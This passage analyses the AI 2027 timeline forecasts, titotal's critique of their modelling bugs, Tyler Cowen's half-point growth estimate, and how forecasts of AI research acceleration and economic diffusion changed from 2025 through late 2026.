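The historical data could not settle the matter either. METR's trend rested on 11 AI models at the time. titotal fitted two different accelerating curves to it, each with three adjustable parameters, and both matched the past about equally well. For 2030, one projected an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. The AI 2027 authors liked this part of the critique and agreed that many futures fit the data.

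titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it could reproduce the past. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, purely because AI was helping with the research. Jurkovic, one of the forecasters, had put AI's contribution at only 3–30%. The median simulation also fitted METR's measurements badly, especially when it used the superexponential curve.

The cause was largely a bug. The simulation raised the speed-up from 1.1 in 2025 to Lifland's 8.5 at the superhuman coder by multiplying it by equal factors, which gives $\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06$ at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to multiply only the part above 1, which gives $1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87$. Extended to earlier years, the faulty version fell below 1, implying that AI had once slowed researchers down. Fixing the bug made the median date about nine months later. All the corrections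 together, including Johnson's and a few of the team's own, moved Lifland's median under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

titotal thought the forecasters' preferred method, the one based on RE-Bench, was worse. They had fitted a curve to the scores, but the simulation didn't use it. Each forecaster had simply entered his own estimate of when AI would reach the required score. titotal also found that a graph the team had been sharing as its prediction hadn't come from the model at all.

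These are serious faults in a forecast whose readers could easily mistake the graphs for plain extrapolation. But they don't show that the dates are wrong, and titotal offered no alternative forecast. The authors eventually became more confident in the superexponential curve, and by December they thought they should have given it more than 45% probability. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by METR's human-based measure, so if such an AI is possible, growth must speed up at some point. This is a good argument for eventual acceleration but a weak one for acceleration starting in 2025, and Lifland's own intuition was that the acceleration would become substantial only at horizons of weeks to months.

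### Cowen and the question of peer review

Cowen thought the critique vindicated his call for peer review and formal modelling. He added a note to his post on Marginal Revolution calling the authors' first reply a "not very good non-response".

That reply was a comment by Lifland, speaking for himself and Kokotajlo. He apologised for the misleading graph, dropped one argument for acceleration that titotal had shown to support the opposite conclusion, and awarded titotal $500. He defended using judgement where data are lacking, and said the model was still the least bad available. He had already released a revised version, with medians of 2029 and 2030 for the two methods. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't significantly move the team's overall median, but later edited the comment to say that it might.

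Calling the reply a "non-response" is unfair, because it conceded so many specific errors. But Lifland also said he hadn't had time to look closely at titotal's section on research speed-ups, which is where the nine-month bug was.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, objected to Cowen's conclusion and called the demand for traditional peer review absurd, since a qualified stranger had just reviewed the work in public and the authors were fixing it: "This is the peer! This is the review!" The blogger dynomight (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, agreed that open argument works better than journals, where a few distracted reviewers glance at a paper whose authors have done their best to hide its flaws. A commenter there replied that machine learning already works rather like this, and works worse than the rest of computer science,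 because only famous papers attract public critics, while peer review at least makes somebody read the ordinary ones.

titotal said he looked into AI 2027's model only because it kept spreading. Public review took less than three months, much less time than review at most journals, but by then almost a million people had visited the website. The authors had collected comments on drafts before publication, but the bug remained in the published model. A journal's reviewers might well have asked how the model performed on past data, though they often don't run an author's code.

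The episode gives more support to Cowen's call for formal modelling. titotal could find the errors because Lifland and Jurkovic had published their assumptions as a program. Nobody can check Cowen's own half-point forecast by running it backwards, because it isn't based on a model.

### What the errors mean for diffusion

titotal's critique has little bearing on how quickly AI would spread, because the timelines model stops at the superhuman coder. Cowen's February argument gains no direct support from the bugs, and it would lose none if the team had made no mistakes.

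The model's errors don't refute the scenario either, because the scenario wasn't derived from the model. Lifland told Filan that the timelines and take-off forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning, partly because the authors finished the forecasts late and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The forecasts influenced the spacing of the milestones, but if the dates came first, the model provides little independent evidence for them.

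titotal's broader complaint was that people were making life decisions on the strength of such a model. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a writer on the forum LessWrong praised his technical work but thought he was much too confident about this conclusion. Lifland's example was someone deciding whether to go to law school, an expensive choice that pays off over decades. Ignoring AI amounts to assuming that it will change little in that time, which is also a forecast. For that decision, though, the future lawyer needs to know when courts and law firms will let AI do the work, as well as when AI will be able to do it, and the timelines model covers only the second.

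Later dates affect diffusion indirectly by giving firms and regulators more time to adapt before the most capable systems arrive, so the economy could absorb more of the change gradually. They also strengthen Leicht's objection. The authors could reply that investors would wait a year for the explosion to finish, but if it begins in 2030 instead of 2027, AI companies have three more years of growing bills to cover first. Most of that money would have to come from customers, or from investors impressed by sales to customers, so the pace of research would depend partly on the pace of diffusion.

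## How the forecasts have fared, July 2025 to December 2026

Cowen gave almost the same forecast in 2026 as in 2025. AI 2027's forecasts moved later at the end of 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. By November they had AI taking over AI research in 2027, as in the scenario.

### Cowen's half point, a year later

Cowen restated his argument about bottlenecks in *The Economist* in July 2025, as Marginal Revolution noted. In January 2026 he repeated his estimate that AI would add half a percentage point a year to American growth, this time on the technology show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he said a full point was possible but wouldn't make it his main forecast. He expected AI to save people in government, universities and much of healthcare a little time and give them a little more leisure.

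Cowen repeated the estimate in May, in a speech at the Sana AI Summit in New York. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he put the slow part of the economy at 40–50% of GDP and contrasted his forecast with the 20% or 40% growth that some people in Silicon Valley talk about.

Cowen did, however, talk more about disruption than he had before. He told the audience that AI would not cause mass unemployment, but that nearly all of them would end up with jobs radically different from the ones they had expected. He thought Manhattan lawyers, consultants and finance partners had the most to lose. In January he had already described a singer who recorded demos for country songwriters and whose income fell to zero in 2025 because the songwriters switched to AI.

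A year earlier he had told Patel that people would hardly notice the extra growth in any one year. Both statements can be true if AI changes jobs much more than it increases output. But if most office jobs are about to change, slow adoption explains less of his low growth estimate, and bottlenecks have to explain more.

Cowen has also begun to connect his growth estimate to the national debt, though not quite consistently. In the January summary, half a point of extra growth leaves the United States in a precarious position, and he expects about six years of 7% inflation to shrink the debt. In May he said growth of 2.5% would bring the debt to a manageable level.

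By September he was challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, replied that such people had mostly given him bullish advice, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. Some of them recommend options that pay out only if the whole stock market rises a lot. Yglesias pointed out that they agree with the optimists that AI will transform the economy, and that for an investor this matters more than the chance of extinction. (Nobody collects on a bet that everyone will die.)

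This is a fair answer, but Nvidia's success doesn't count against Cowen, who is also bullish about AI. A bet that separates his view from the one in AI 2027 would have to be about economic growth or something that closely tracks it.

### The authors' dates go out and come back

On 31 December 2025 the AI 2027 team released a new forecasting model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before then. The new milestone, the "automated coder", is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

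The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors had moved autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s, and superintelligence to 2034. Comparing the new forecasts with 2027 exaggerates the change, because 2027 was the scenario's date, not the authors' median forecast. Lifland's median moved by only about two years, from 2030 for the superhuman coder to early 2032 for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone.

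The medians then came forward:

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. Both forecasters had assumed that time horizons were doubling every five and a half months. Kokotajlo cut this to four months and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

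Time horizons have an awkward weakness as a basis for forecasts, since nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In August the team added a method based on uplift, the number of times faster that engineers work with AI than without it. If the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months

$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1. That excess has to grow 19-fold, which takes about 21 months and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Engineers' reports are a poor guide to the current uplift. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, while a METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low. Starting from 1.2 would delay the automated coder by only about a year, and a doubling time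 of 10 months would delay it by almost two.

A third method, which extrapolates AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because all three agreed. But the same few people chose the inputs for each method, and AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured results they already believed. The team also clarified that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

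### How the authors graded the scenario

In February 2026 the AI 2027 team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that this average depended mostly on benchmark scores and data centre construction. In the team's own grading, AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and AI companies' revenue had reached 80%. One of the scenario's authors later replied that revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

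By August the team put the pace at 70–90%. It had also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research when the scenario began, so on that measure events were still well behind. The team counted the mid-2026 chapter, in which the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects into one national effort, as more of a miss. They thought the fictional OpenBrain had better security than the real companies. Their biggest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though they suspected they had picked a bad survey question. They did better on the gap between American and Chinese models. They had predicted six months and now estimated seven.

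These grades provide little evidence for or against Cowen's argument. Of the measures discussed, revenue is the most closely related to diffusion, and the predictions that would test his argument most directly, about robot factories and special economic zones, can't be graded until 2028.

### Research speeds up inside Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in computing power could not explain the current acceleration, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of it to AI assistance.

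The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the investigators analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

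Doubling a company's overall progress takes much more than doubling its researchers' speed. If algorithms account for only half of progress, as AI 2027 assumes, they have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allowed for a range of two to three times. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. In her simple model, algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, so it rises only with the square root of labour:

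$$\text{algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experimental computing power}}$$

Making it two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Because ideas get harder to find as research advances, she guessed that the current figure might be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported twelve. Neither number is a measurement, and hers depends heavily on the square root. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a firmer figure. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the paper warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

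Five days after METR's report, the AI 2027 team changed its forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, which it put at five months ahead of the scenario. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in proportional terms, the result is $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$.) In February the team had given the scenario one of its worst marks on the speed-up of research. Some of the change must come from better measurement, since the earlier mark relied on the team's own estimates and METR had access to company data.

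All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They also gave a 35–65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

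One of their methods was to keep only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate. The median prediction of those runs was February 2027, or later if the runs also had to show slower progress in May 2026. But even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When something so unlikely happens, the model may well be wrong, and if it is, its few matching runs are a poor guide to what comes next. They looked for a fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

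Others moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reported that Patel, who a year earlier had thought even AGI was a decade or two away, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This supports the authors in their dispute with Newman about Amdahl's law, but only for speed-ups of around two or three times, and the scenario's later stages need speed-ups of hundreds of times. A report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion even after AI has automated research. Researchers can't divide up work in which each experiment depends on the result of the last.

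### Customers and firms

METR's result concerns the first of the four stages that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published less than two weeks after AI 2027. The stages are the invention of new methods, the development of products that use them, the adoption of those products by people and firms, and the slower diffusion of the technology through society as organisations and rules adapt to it. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the last stages to take decades because people and institutions set the pace, a view close to Cowen's.

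AI has moved quickly from invention to adoption in software. The AI Futures Project noted in April that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In the wider economy, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the newest models came out.

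Surveys like these can overstate or understate AI's effect. If Cowen is right that hospital administrators will take some of AI's benefits as leisure, a hospital could count as an adopter without treating more patients. And a firm that hardly uses AI today could still lose its business to one that does.

Revenue is a better measure of how much customers value AI, although competition may keep prices well below what AI is worth to them. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its quarter-on-quarter growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%, but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow almost fivefold in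 a year. OpenAI did worse in the autumn. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

These sales weaken Leicht's objection that AI companies would run short of money before an intelligence explosion could start. They weaken Cowen's forecast much less. At their autumn rates, the two companies together bring in about $120 billion a year in sales, less than half a per cent of American GDP, and some of that comes from abroad.

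AI's success in software may also carry over less well to work whose results are harder to check. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that AI's time horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks with results that are easy and inexpensive to check than on METR's usual tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times longer. Programmers can check a program by running tests that it passes or fails, but nobody can check a hospital's reorganisation that way before trying it.

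Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani made a similar distinction in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), published the same day as the AI 2027 team's November update. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They still expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, so they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

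In his August forecast, Lifland shortened his estimate of the time from automated coding to far more capable AI, partly because he expects AI to automate chip production and the wider economy along the way. He thinks AI will help with its own adoption. The AI 2027 team disagrees on this point with Kapoor and his co-authors, who expect people to keep limiting how fast AI spreads.

### Growth and productivity

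By mid-2026 AI had visibly changed American investment. Carollo and colleagues found a steep rise in spending on data centres and higher prices for inputs such as memory chips. But they judged AI's effect on productivity growth to be small so far. Although productivity growth had picked up, they thought the causes probably predated the spread of generative AI.

Building data centres adds to GDP even if the AI they run never makes customers more productive, so a construction boom can look like the first sign of explosive growth. But subtracting data centre spending from GDP growth doesn't show how the economy would have done without AI. Yglesias argued that the builders, electricians and capital would have gone to other projects, and imported chips add nothing to GDP because statisticians deduct imports.

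Forecasters who agree that AI is improving very fast still disagree widely about economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) wrote that the explosion in capabilities was already happening, citing OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. Yet they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Like Cowen, they combine enthusiasm with caution, but they expect AI to add four to six times as much to annual growth as he does. After 15 years, the economy would be 45% larger than today on his forecast and nearly twice as large as today on theirs.

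Anthropic's economic scenarios have growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year, and Cowen's 2.5% is close to the lowest. The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle discussed these scenarios in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). By her account, the spread of broadband added about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s, twice what Cowen expects from AI. That boost lasted only a few years, though, while Cowen forecasts a lasting change. Coyle also complained that studies of AI concentrate on productivity and rarely examine what people will want to buy with the gains. Cowen's bottlenecks are nearly all on the supply side, so weak demand would be a further reason to expect slow growth.

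The figures so far can't test the scenario's economic forecast. AI 2027 doesn't predict a boom in ordinary output before 2028, and an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory could be well under way while GDP grew at its usual 2%. Cowen's forecast is hard to confirm because the increase is small compared with the normal variation in growth. If growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, an increase of half a point would need about $(2 \times 1.5/0.5)^2 = 36$ years of data to stand out by two standard errors. Several years of 5% growth would count against his forecast much sooner, and an economy doubling every year would do so almost immediately.
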